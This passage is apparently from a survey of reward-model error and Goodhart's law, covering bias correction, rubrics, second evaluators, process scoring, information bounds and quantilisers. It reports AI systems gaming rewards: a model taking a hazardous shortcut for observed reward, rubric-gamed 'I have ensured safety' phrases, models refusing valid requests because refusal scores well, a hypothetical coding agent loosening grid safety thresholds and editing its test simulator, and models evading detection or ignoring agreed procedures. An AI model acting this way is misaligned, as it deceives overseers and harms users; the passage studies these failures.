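Suppose that, among comparisons about dangerous requests, a refusal appears only in the preferred answer 30% of the time and only in the rejected answer 50% of the time. If refusal is a single feature, $u$ averages −0.2. If its average is 0.05 in the rest of the data, $\Delta$ is −0.25, and the predicted effect of training is that the model refuses dangerous requests less often. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data matters because preferred answers may contain more of almost every feature simply by being longer.

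To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on comparisons from Dolci, a widely used open dataset, and examined how its answers changed. Predictions based on features of the answers explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. These are harder to make because each kind is often only about 0.1% of the data and may have little effect on the model.

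The 90% figure is impressive, but it covers only changes in behaviour that the autoencoder's features could represent, because the same autoencoder defined the features and measured the changes. The prompts also came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the predictions would hold for unfamiliar requests. The researchers kept only effects that had the same direction in two separate halves of the data, but pure noise would pass that check half the time.

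Separate benchmarks confirmed one important prediction, that the model would refuse fewer harmful requests after training on the comparisons. The same happened with three other models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement, so the comparisons had taught them to refuse less in general.

Some of the other predicted side effects were confined to a few topics. The model became more flattering towards people with speculative physics theories, and it invented more web links when answering questions about sensitive subjects. Its scores on general tests of flattery were already high before this training and changed only slightly afterwards. An evaluator who used only those tests would probably have missed the change in its answers about physics.

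Bhalla and colleagues also found that omitted features can change together. They altered the training to suppress one of five formatting habits at a time (bold type, dashes, emojis, horizontal lines or tables). The model usually cut back on the other habits too, as if all five were partly a single style. The effect was narrower when the researchers used features from the autoencoder to identify the habit, so the habits are related but at least partly separable. The model also became more willing to write questionable fan fiction even after the researchers had removed the comparisons they could identify as teaching it. They suspect that related examples elsewhere in the data had the same effect.

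It is less clear how widely such effects spread. Wang and colleagues conclude from other experiments that a model that learns apparently harmless shortcuts can become deceptive on unrelated tasks, and that later safety training may not undo this. Shin found a more selective pattern, in which most of the models that ignored the instruction to read files individually still recorded a reason for every decision when asked to.

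### Patterns that somebody looked for

Nearly all this evidence comes from researchers who were looking for a particular pattern. If they tested 200 features that have no effect on a score, about ten would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance, and a paper that reported only those ten would make noise look systematic. Even when every reported pattern is real, researchers studied length, flattery and cheating because people had already noticed these problems, and there are fewer papers on evaluators whose errors follow no obvious pattern.

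The grid games show how the choice of test can favour one answer. The designers built one game so that its observed and hidden rewards could differ. In that game, Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini took a hazardous short cut and earned an observed reward of 28.1 but a hidden reward of only 13.4. In a second group of games, the designers made the two rewards identical, so no gap was possible. The results show that models exploit a gap between the rewards when there is one, but not how often ordinary evaluations have one.

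Shin registered eight statistical tests before running any experiments and also reported the two that found no effect, which makes selective reporting less likely. In one of those two, making the batch tool inaccurate did not significantly change how often models used it. But registration does not make the tasks representative. Shin set out to study procedures that leave little trace in the final text, and a random sample of instructions might have produced a much smaller gap.

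Bhalla and colleagues searched much more broadly. They covered every group of features that the autoencoder had produced, so they did not have to guess in advance that physics questions would matter. However, they chose which results to highlight, describing them as among "the most interesting and egregious", so the correlations for all groups of features are better evidence about the remainder than the highlighted examples.

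Selection can also hide patterns, because researchers can report only the ones they detect. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of cheating and concealment, they may have learned to evade detection while continuing the harmful behaviour.

The percentages in these studies cannot be combined into an estimate of how much of a score's error is systematic, because Goel and colleagues explained differences between models' average scores, while Bhalla and colleagues explained changes in groups of features. To estimate this for its own grader, the library would have to apply the tests to a random sample of summaries, with a list of features fixed in advance.

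Training provides some evidence that does not depend on a researcher's guess. If the errors were as patternless as the output of a hash function, a policy would have no general habit to learn from them. The model trained against four judges seems to have found strategies that worked on all of them, though nobody had specified them in advance. The legal reasoning model's habit of writing longer answers with more jargon is similar evidence. These habits show that the errors contain a pattern simple enough for a policy to learn. But training favours the errors that are easiest to exploit, so these results don't show how much of the remaining error is noise.

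## Can the remainder be modelled and added to the score?

Developers can model any part of a score's error that follows a pattern and correct for it. They can also expand the score with more criteria, a second evaluator or a record of how the system worked. Each method removes some kinds of error and leaves others. The corrected score still has a remainder because it is finite too.

### Subtracting a known bias

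If a feature of the output predicts the error, the library can use the specialists' estimates to measure the pattern and then subtract it. For the grader that adds 0.5 marks per 100 words, the corrected mark for a summary $y$ of $L(y)$ words is

$$S'(y) = S(y) - 0.5\,\frac{L(y)}{100}$$

A 600-word summary marked 9 then gets 6, and a 200-word summary marked 7.5 gets 6.5, so the correction reverses their order.

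The library has to fit its correction to the error in the marks rather than to the marks themselves. Suppose that every extra 100 words also adds 0.3 to a summary's true value. Marks then rise by 0.8 per 100 words, but only 0.5 of that is bias, so subtracting the full 0.8 would penalise useful length. The library cannot tell from the marks alone how much of the rise is bias. The same caution applies to the benchmark length-controlled AlpacaEval. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it as adjusting an AI judge's preferences for verbosity, which is right only if the extra length has no value.

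Subtraction removes errors that a measured feature predicts, but not fresh noise, hash errors or a bias that depends on an unmeasured feature.

### Adding criteria

If the score omits a quality, the library can add a criterion for it to the judge's rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

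where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The two summaries that gave the size of a trial as 120 and 12 both scored 8. A new criterion, "states the number of patients correctly", with a weight of 2, would put the accurate one 2 marks ahead.

The new criterion corrects the omission only if the judge can check the summary against the paper. The weights may also be wrong, and a policy may satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. Shan and Shao describe models that write "I have ensured safety" without doing the reasoning, and models that refuse valid requests because refusing scores well on safety.

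Some developers revise the rubric as the policy changes. In one system that Shan and Shao describe, the vague criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The revised criterion is much harder to satisfy with empty phrases, but it applies to only one problem, and a person or program has to check that 144 is right.

Shan and Shao also propose a way to detect when a criterion's meaning has drifted during training. The developer keeps a fixed set of answers, has the evaluator rescore them at each stage, and calculates 1 minus the correlation between the new scores and the original ones. This would detect many changes in the evaluator, but not gaming by the policy, which Shan and Shao also list as a cause of drift. If the evaluator never changes, its scores for the fixed answers don't change either, so the measure stays at zero however much the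 policy exploits the criterion. To detect gaming, the developer would also need to have people check new answers.

### When a second evaluator helps

Mahran gives a condition for an added evaluator to increase what a group of evaluators can distinguish. It must separate at least one pair of outputs that all the existing evaluators treat as the same. To help the library, the difference between those outputs must also bear on value. If $S_1$ is the existing score and $S_2$ the new one, there must be summaries $y$ and $y'$ with

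$$S_1(y) = S_1(y'), \qquad S_2(y) \ne S_2(y'), \qquad V(y) \ne V(y')$$

A program that detects rhyme separates many tied summaries but doesn't help the library's readers. Comparing the numbers in a summary with those in the paper can separate the summary that gives 120 from the one that gives 12. The new evaluator must also rate the better summary higher more often than not, and the combined score must use that rating.

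Requiring exact ties is too strict a test for some graders. A reward model that gives every summary a slightly different score leaves no ties, so by Mahran's condition a second evaluator could add nothing, even if the reward model's scores were mostly error. A better test for such graders is whether using both scores predicts true value more accurately than using the old score alone.

Tian and colleagues prove that reprocessing one score cannot substitute for a second score. Suppose each summary has an observed mark and a second mark that nobody has calculated, for example from a grader that also reads the paper. The two marks might always agree, or the second might always be 3 lower. The observed marks would be the same in both cases, so the library could not use them alone to work out which case it was in, even by clipping extreme marks, taking medians or rescaling each batch. Outside knowledge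 might still help. If the library knew that this model had never written a summary worth more than 6, a run of 8s would be suspicious.

A second score doesn't always help either. If something inflates both scores by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change. Tian and colleagues show that, in this case, the false-alarm rate and miss rate of any test based on that difference add up to at least 100%, which is no better than guessing. Comparing the scores in an ensemble therefore doesn't reveal errors that all its members share.

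Their training method, STAR-GRPO, uses disagreement to decide how much to learn from each answer. In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored its answers against a rubric, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored them without one. If the rubric score exceeded the other score by $D$, the answer's weight in training was

$$w = e^{-2\,\max(0,\; D/0.1 - 1.645)}$$

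An answer kept its full weight if the gap was below about 0.16, but a gap of 0.3 cut the weight to about 7%. The rubric score remained the target. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the results and played no part in training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |

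The independent score rose while the rubric score fell, as one would expect if the method reduced exploitation of the rubric, but the gap shrank by only about a fifth. The independent judge is also a language model, so it may share some errors with the other two.

In another experiment, the error came from how the system passed text to the reward model. Language models represent tokens by numbers, and the numbering varies between models. The system sent one model's numbers straight to a reward model with a different numbering, so the reward model scored text that no user would see. Ordinary training raised this faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6, and answers grew to the maximum length. Tian and colleagues then converted each answer to normal text before scoring it. Training on the repaired score raised it from 3.1 to 4.9, and the faulty score ended at −0.6. Much of this benefit may come from replacing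 the faulty score as the target, not from the weighting. The same reward model supplied both scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the answers.

A second evaluator also has to observe the property that is wrong. Li and Shi (2026) call this the coverage principle in *Interaction Scaling*. In their test, an AI judge rated 15 academic figures from screenshots and called 14 of them perfect. A program that measured the position of every element found only 3 without defects. The screenshots had cut off content that ran outside the frame, and some overlaps were too small for the judge to notice. When a model revised its work using these measurements, it removed 40% to 74% of the layout defects in figures, slides, web pages and animations.

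Those percentages probably overstate the improvement. The same program guided the revisions and counted the remaining defects, and the system kept whichever version scored best, so revision could never make the measured result worse. The program also doesn't measure whether a figure is informative, so a figure could lose content and still score better because its layout was cleaner.

### Scoring the process

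A score for the final result ties an agent that worked carefully with one that was lucky or cheated. Scoring the process can separate them, but only if the process score contains information that the evaluator doesn't already have. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measure this as

$$\Delta(S) = m(E \mid T, C, S) - m(E \mid T, C)$$

$E$ is a later consequence that matters, $T$ is the visible outcome, $C$ is the cost and $S$ is the process score. The function $m$ measures how well the listed information predicts $E$. A process score can correlate strongly with $E$ and still have a $\Delta$ of zero if the outcome and cost already supply the same information.

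In the experiment, AI agents read reports of software bugs and wrote tests to detect them. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once somebody fixes it. The agents could run their tests on the faulty code but never saw the fix. The visible outcome was whether the finished test ran and whether it failed on the faulty code. The researchers then checked privately whether the test passed with the real fix, passed again on a second run, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 of those met the private standard.

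Five AI judges read the record of each attempt and rated the quality of the work on five criteria. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Outcome and cost alone gave an AUC of about 0.83.

| Judge | AUC on its own | Gain over outcome and cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.642 | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
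| 8 billion | 0.676 | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| 14 billion | 0.665 | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| 14 billion, reasoning before scoring | 0.700 | 0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| 32 billion | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Only the largest of the five judges added anything detectable. In Yan and colleagues' direct comparisons, it also beat each of the others by 0.027 to 0.036, with every interval above zero. The smaller judges may still have added a little, because their estimated gains were all below about 0.024, the smallest gain the researchers had confirmed their method could detect.

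Simple counts could replace much of the largest judge's contribution. Adding eight of them to the baseline, including the number of files the agent read and whether it ever ran its own test, reduced the judge's gain from 0.050 to 0.020, with an interval that just included zero. The gain was also larger for attempts by the smallest agent (0.110), whose outcomes and costs predicted the private result poorly, than for attempts by the largest (0.012).

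The study doesn't establish that a judge needs 32 billion parameters. Its main comparison included only one judge of that size, and two of the seven code repositories supplied 91% of the successes. Hiding the output of the agents' tools made no detectable difference to the largest judge's accuracy, so that judge may have relied on the agents' accounts of their work. No agent was trained on the judges' scores, but one that was could learn to write better accounts without doing better work, much as the models in Shin's experiments agreed to a procedure and then ignored it.

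### Lowering scores under uncertainty

A reward model may score unfamiliar outputs too highly. If developers can tell where it is uncertain, they can lower its scores there. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how far they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three existing rules are special or approximate cases of one formula:

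$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The mean is taken over the possible scores $r$ for one output. The result approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest possible score as $\beta$ shrinks. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the result equals their mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times their variance.

Suppose five reward models score two summaries. All five give summary A a 7. Four give summary B a 9, and the fifth gives it a 2.

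| Rule | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 7.6 |
| Lowest score | 7 | 2 |
| Formula with $\beta = 2$ | 7 | 5.0 |
| Mean minus variance$/2\beta$, with $\beta = 2$ | 7 | 5.2 |

The average favours B and the other rules favour A. Lowering B's score prevents a mistake if the fifth model scored it low because of an error the others missed, but causes one if B is an excellent summary that scored low only because it is unusual. The correction therefore removes overestimates where the models disagree, but it also underrates good outputs that are unfamiliar to them. It can't remove an overestimate that all five share, because their scores then agree.

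The estimated uncertainty must also track the actual error. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%. The variance rule can also lower a score too much. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives summary B a score of −2.2, which is lower than the score from any of the five models, whereas the full formula gives 2.8. Hahami and colleagues recommend taking $\beta$ from the penalty that keeps a policy close to its original model, which would leave no extra setting to choose. But they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and that they equate them for simplicity.

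### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

A more ambitious approach is to assign probabilities to different accounts of what people value and maximise expected value across them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the library's readers care only about accuracy and a 40% chance that they care only about clarity. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 1. Putting all the effort into accuracy gives a value of 1 if readers care about accuracy and 0 if they care about clarity, for an average of 0.6. Maximising expected value puts 69% of the effort into accuracy and gives 0.83 or 0.55, for an average of 0.72.

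Under uncertainty, the best plan here still puts some effort into the less likely quality because returns diminish. If value rose in direct proportion to effort, the best plan would put everything into accuracy even if its probability were only 50.1%. The neglect of clarity would look like Goodhart's law, but no other plan would do better given the same information.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong claimed that this kind of uncertainty could overcome Goodhart's law. Abram Demski had made the same claim about the regressional case, but he withdraws it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, concluding that Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully overcome even that case.

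The contest between 1,000 drafts shows how the correction can fail. The true value and the error both had a standard deviation of 1, so halving the winning score of 4.6 gave the right forecast of 2.3. If the library wrongly believed that the error had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would multiply the score by 0.8 and expect 3.7. The same draft would still win, but when some scores are noisier than others, wrong beliefs about the noise can also change which draft wins.

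A later essay, *AISC team report*, accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. It argues that no real agent would have such beliefs, because prior probabilities are hard to specify and the calculations may be too large. The best actions also tend to differ from those the designers have data on, so the agent depends most on its prior beliefs where nobody has tested them.

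One commenter who defended the Bayesian approach agreed that the true preferences must be among the possibilities the agent considers. The commenter proposed to guarantee this by defining the true preferences as whatever a specified procedure produces, but left open whether uncertainty could remove the problem completely. Under that definition, the agent can no longer omit the true preferences, but the procedure may misrepresent what people value.

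### The regress of corrected scores

The same difficulty arises for every correction in this section. Specialists can check the grader, but this raises the question of who checks the specialists. Adding five criteria to a score shrinks its level sets but does not eliminate them. Mahran notes that a sharper evaluator has its own limits, and that the sequence of evaluators has no privileged end point.

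In a post that Kaj_Sotala (2020) shared on LessWrong as *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that explaining why Goodhart's law is bad requires saying that optimising a measure led to worse results. That judgement requires a standard, and any such standard, examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own.

Commenters replied that a true goal might exist even if nobody could write it down, although some doubted that people's values are coherent enough for that. Another reply was that Goodhart's law often weakens the link between a measure and a goal without reversing it, and that people can usually work out the range in which a measure is good enough.

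The regress also doesn't prevent people from finding particular mistakes. The library can look up the number of patients in the paper and show that the grader overrated the summary that says 12, without needing a perfect standard for summaries.

Whether an endless series of corrections leaves a large error depends on how much each one removes. If the error starts at 100 units and each round of correction removes 30% of what remains, the error after $n$ rounds is $100 \times 0.7^n$ units. That is about 2.8 units after ten rounds, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue.

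Training may also produce new behaviour that the corrected score misjudges. If this adds 5 units after each correction, the error $E_n$ follows

$$E_{n+1} = 0.7\,E_n + 5$$

It stops changing when the 30% removed equals the 5 added, at $5/0.3 \approx 16.7$. Two other assumptions give worse results:

| Assumption | Error after 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Each round removes 30% | 2.8 | Approaches 0 |
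| Each round removes 30%, then 5 units are new | 19.0 | Settles near 17 |
| The share removed halves each round (30%, 15%, 7.5%, ...) | 51 | Settles near 51 |
| Each round removes 30%, but the new error starts at 5 and grows by 10% a round | 35 | Grows without limit |

An endless regress therefore doesn't always mean an endless loss, but it can. In the last row, the error falls to about 32 after seven rounds, then rises and passes its original level in round 22. An agent that keeps gaining tools might follow this pattern, since the number of qualities to check can grow faster than the number of tools.

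These rates are assumptions. STAR-GRPO closed about 21% of the gap between the rubric and the independent judge with a single correction, but a third or fourth evaluator might find much less to correct. When other researchers repeatedly retrained reward models in simulation, the improvements began to level off after the third round, which is closer to the table's third row than to its first.

These calculations also have to use the error on the outputs that optimisation selects, because the average error can be small even when rare outputs have large errors.

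## How complete must a score be, and does weaker optimisation lower the requirement?

Every correction to a score requires somebody to supply information about what people value. Several researchers have tried to work out how much of this information a powerful system would need before it could safely maximise a score. The answer depends on how hard the system optimises and on whether a short description can capture what people value.

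### Bits in a score and bits in a scoring rule

The size of a score is separate from the size of the rule that produces it. Suppose a grader accepts or rejects each of 1,000 possible summaries with a one-bit verdict. If half the summaries are acceptable and they follow no pattern, writing down the rule takes about 1,000 bits. But a very short rule, such as "return the summary unchanged", can produce a score that contains everything in the summary.

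*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the information in a scoring rule by the mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ between the true reward $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$. If the system builds its proxy from a designer's $k$-bit description of people's preferences, the mutual information is at most $k$ bits.

The number of parameters in a reward model does not measure how much information it contains about what the library's readers want, since 7 billion random parameters would contain none. A set of 100,000 comparisons supplies at most 100,000 bits, if the choice of pairs conveys nothing. But reward models usually start from a language model that has already learned something about human values from text people wrote, and a fair count has to include that information too.

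### What a perfect maximiser would need

Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.

The agent is compared with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximises a reward unrelated to those preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera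 images might rearrange the world to produce them. A "catastrophe" is an expected true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the two baselines.

Their main theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $\bar V$ is the primordial value, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the misdirected agent obtains. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, so the right-hand factor measures how different two such coins are. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could produce it, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the highest attainability of any outcome.

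The paper proves a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome is attainable in one environment out of 1,000, and 90% of policies lead somewhere safe. An agent that picks a policy at random gets a safe outcome 90% of the time, while an agent that maximises a meaningless reward does so only 1% of the time. In this case the bound uses $\bar V$ alone, and raising the maximiser's success rate to 50% takes at least 2,300 bits.

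Most of that information is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. A designer could rank a list of safe outcomes at the top of the proxy, and the agent would choose the first one it could reach. The list would need about 680 entries, or roughly 5,500 bits, to achieve the 50% rate. If the designer knew which outcomes were attainable, naming one safe outcome would take about 8 bits.

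### Where the astronomical number comes from

Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is impractical, using the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. The agent reduces the number of cuts by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks, but there are too many others to list. An outcome here is a complete record of what the agent will observe. Each one might take terabytes to write down, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

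This estimate uses the length of an outcome's description, but the theorem depends on the rarity of safe outcomes. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long the full record is. With that rarity and an attainability of one in a billion, the simple case gives a bound of about 9 billion bits for a threshold of 0.5. That is 1.1 gigabytes, less than the storage for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The requirement would reach terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes were about as rare as one in $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$.

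Safe outcomes may well be that rare among all conceivable records, because most conceivable records are gibberish. But the theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. True value then has as little pattern as a hash function's output, so a designer cannot use a general instruction such as "keep the hospitals supplied with power". People's actual values have far more structure than the theorem assumes.

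A second theorem allows some generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into groups, that all the outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and that the groups are independent of one another. The bound depends on how attainable whole groups are. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping need not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, where every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, the bound doesn't change.

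For the opposite case, suppose each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and each group contains 10 million outcomes. Almost every group then contains something attainable. With 1% of groups safe and a threshold of 0.5, the simple bound falls from about 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits. The requirement therefore depends mainly on how well values generalise, which the paper leaves largely to future work. Its theorems do not fully support its claim to cover "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines".

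The theorems also assume that what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that nobody revises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, so that the designer can answer questions about situations that actually arise. In the simple case, this lowers the requirement from thousands of bits to about 8, if the designer can answer before the agent does anything irreversible.

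### How much a comparison label reveals

Whatever the requirement is, comparison labels may supply much less than one bit each. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, modifies the Bradley–Terry model to allow for raters' limited attention. If $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a rater would see after careful study, the log-odds of choosing the better output are

$$b + a\,\Delta$$

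where $a$ measures attention and $b$ is a default tendency, such as a preference for a familiar format. Raters may split evenly between two summaries because the summaries are equally good, or because one has an error that nobody noticed. The ordinary model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

With zero attention, labels contain no information about value, even though an even split has the highest possible entropy, one bit per label. When attention $a$ is low, the information in a label is proportional to $a^2$. If two summaries differ by $\Delta = 1$ and there is no default tendency, even a developer who knows $a$ needs a minimum number of labels to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error: 4 if $a = 1$, 325 if $a = 0.1$ and about 32,400 if $a = 0.01$.

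More labels do not remove every distortion. In one of Xing's examples, output A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters slightly favour A over B and A over C, but strongly favour B over C because C's faults are easy to see. The majority prefers the better output in every pair, but fitting one score to each output still ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises its score. If the log-odds of these preferences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C.

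Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to judge which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried about 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. That size matters for training because, when a policy can choose at random, the gaps between scores affect which policy scores best. At 0.33 bits per choice, 9 billion bits would require at least 27 billion comparisons. Judging bars is much simpler than judging text, so the figure for real preference data could be quite different.

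A test on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, found a real but small distortion. Across 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning no single score per model could reproduce it. In simulations, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also combine many people and prompts, so disagreement between voters could cause cycles even if everyone paid full attention.

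### When a slightly wrong description of value is dangerous

A score that includes most of the necessary information may still contain a dangerous mistake. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines which nearly correct proxies lead to the worst possible outcome as optimisation becomes unlimited.

They begin with a finite number of world states that people value between 0 and 1. If people consider no state perfect, one wrong value in the proxy is enough to make a maximiser choose the worst state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, whose four settings people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. If a proxy copies the first three values but gives the crash a 1, a maximiser will choose the crash.

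A proxy needs more errors to guarantee the worst outcome if many states are perfect. If people value 300 of 1,000 states at 1, the highest possible score, and use at least three different values overall, the proxy must be wrong about at least 301 states. It must overrate a terrible state and mark down all 300 perfect ones. But this protection is weak, because a proxy that wrongly gives just one terrible state a 1 would tie it with the perfect states, and an optimiser could still choose it by chance.

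For continuous states, Cross and colleagues require the proxy to be within a tolerance of the true value with high probability over a set of test states. However strict that requirement is, some proxy meets it and still leads to the worst outcome. They construct one by adding a thin spike to the true values at the worst state. The earlier limit on the loss from small errors doesn't apply, because it requires the error to be small everywhere.

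The last model includes every attribute that people care about but lets the proxy trade them off differently from how people do. A state is Pareto-optimal if raising any attribute means lowering another. If the set of possible states is bounded, a proxy of this kind can guarantee a value as low as a given threshold exactly when some Pareto-optimal state has a value that low.

For the recommender with four attributes, where the squares sum to at most 100 and no attribute can fall below 0, the theorem implies that no set of positive weights, however wrong, can push utility below 10. A proxy that weights revenue 1,000 times as heavily as each of the other attributes ends at a utility of about 10.03, which is worse than the 14.1 reached by a proxy that omitted two attributes, and much worse than the best possible 20. Including every attribute protects people when all the efficient compromises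 are acceptable.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that bad proxies exist. The spike is unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to work well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy.

### Stopping before the score turns harmful

Bad proxies of this kind cause harm when they are optimised to or near their maximum, so one response is to stop optimising earlier. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They treat each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point, as in the hackability proof. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which its expected total rises fastest.

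Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can't continue straight ahead, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may lower the true reward. The policy turns again at each further face it reaches, and any of these turns may also cause the true reward to fall.

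Suppose a developer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the next step and the proxy. The proxy rises by $\|R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, where $\|R\|$ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that no policy can influence. A true reward that differs from the proxy by $\theta$ may lie at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ from the step. It falls if that sum exceeds 90°, which happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The rule is therefore to stop when

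$$\frac{\text{gain in expected proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \|R\|\sin\theta$$

Training stops when the proxy's rate of improvement drops below 50% of its maximum if $\theta = 30°$, or below 87% if $\theta = 60°$. The developer can calculate the stopping point from the proxy and $\theta$ alone, without observing any decline in true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid games, random environments and branching trees, with proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but because it must do so for every possible true reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy, it often stops when the actual true reward would have kept rising. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when $\theta$ was small.

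If the developer's estimate of $\theta$ is too large, training stops sooner than necessary but remains safe. If it is too small, the decline can be as bad as with no rule. The rule also requires visit counts, which developers can estimate only noisily by running the policy. The random environments in these tests had at most 512 states, far fewer than the number of partly written summaries a language model can produce.

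### Choosing at random from the best outputs

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without an estimate of the angle. It starts from a distribution of outputs that people trust, such as summaries written by a model that has caused little harm so far. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, ranked by score.

If an output $y$ has probability $\gamma(y)$ in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most $\gamma(y)/q$. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that the output does. Then

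$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\gamma(y)}{q}\,c(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

If ordinary summaries do one unit of harm per thousand, summaries chosen from the top 1% by score do at most one unit per ten. This bound holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful, and however inaccurate the score is for those outputs.

The earlier example with three outputs shows both the benefit and the limit. The good output (true value 0.9) and the fair one (0.6) each appear 49% of the time, and the hack (0.4) appears 2% of the time but scores highest.

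| Fraction kept | Chance of the hack | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 51% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

The best fraction here is 51%, which excludes every fair output. Finding this fraction requires knowing how common the hack is, but a cautious choice limits the damage even without that knowledge.

Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar bound, because an output can be selected only if it appears among the drafts, which happens with probability at most $n\gamma(y)$. Keeping the best of 100 drafts therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, the same limit as choosing from the top 1%. A KL penalty sets no such limit for individual outputs, so with heavy-tailed scores it can allow very rare outputs to become trillions of times more likely with only a small penalty.

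The bound weakens when the system makes a series of choices. If it quantilises each of ten steps separately at $q = 0.1$, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of $10^{10}$. Quantilising complete sequences keeps the factor at 10 but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans, which already contains a great deal of information about what people consider acceptable. Quantilising thus lets the score specify less partly because the distribution supplies some of the information.

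### Limiting capability

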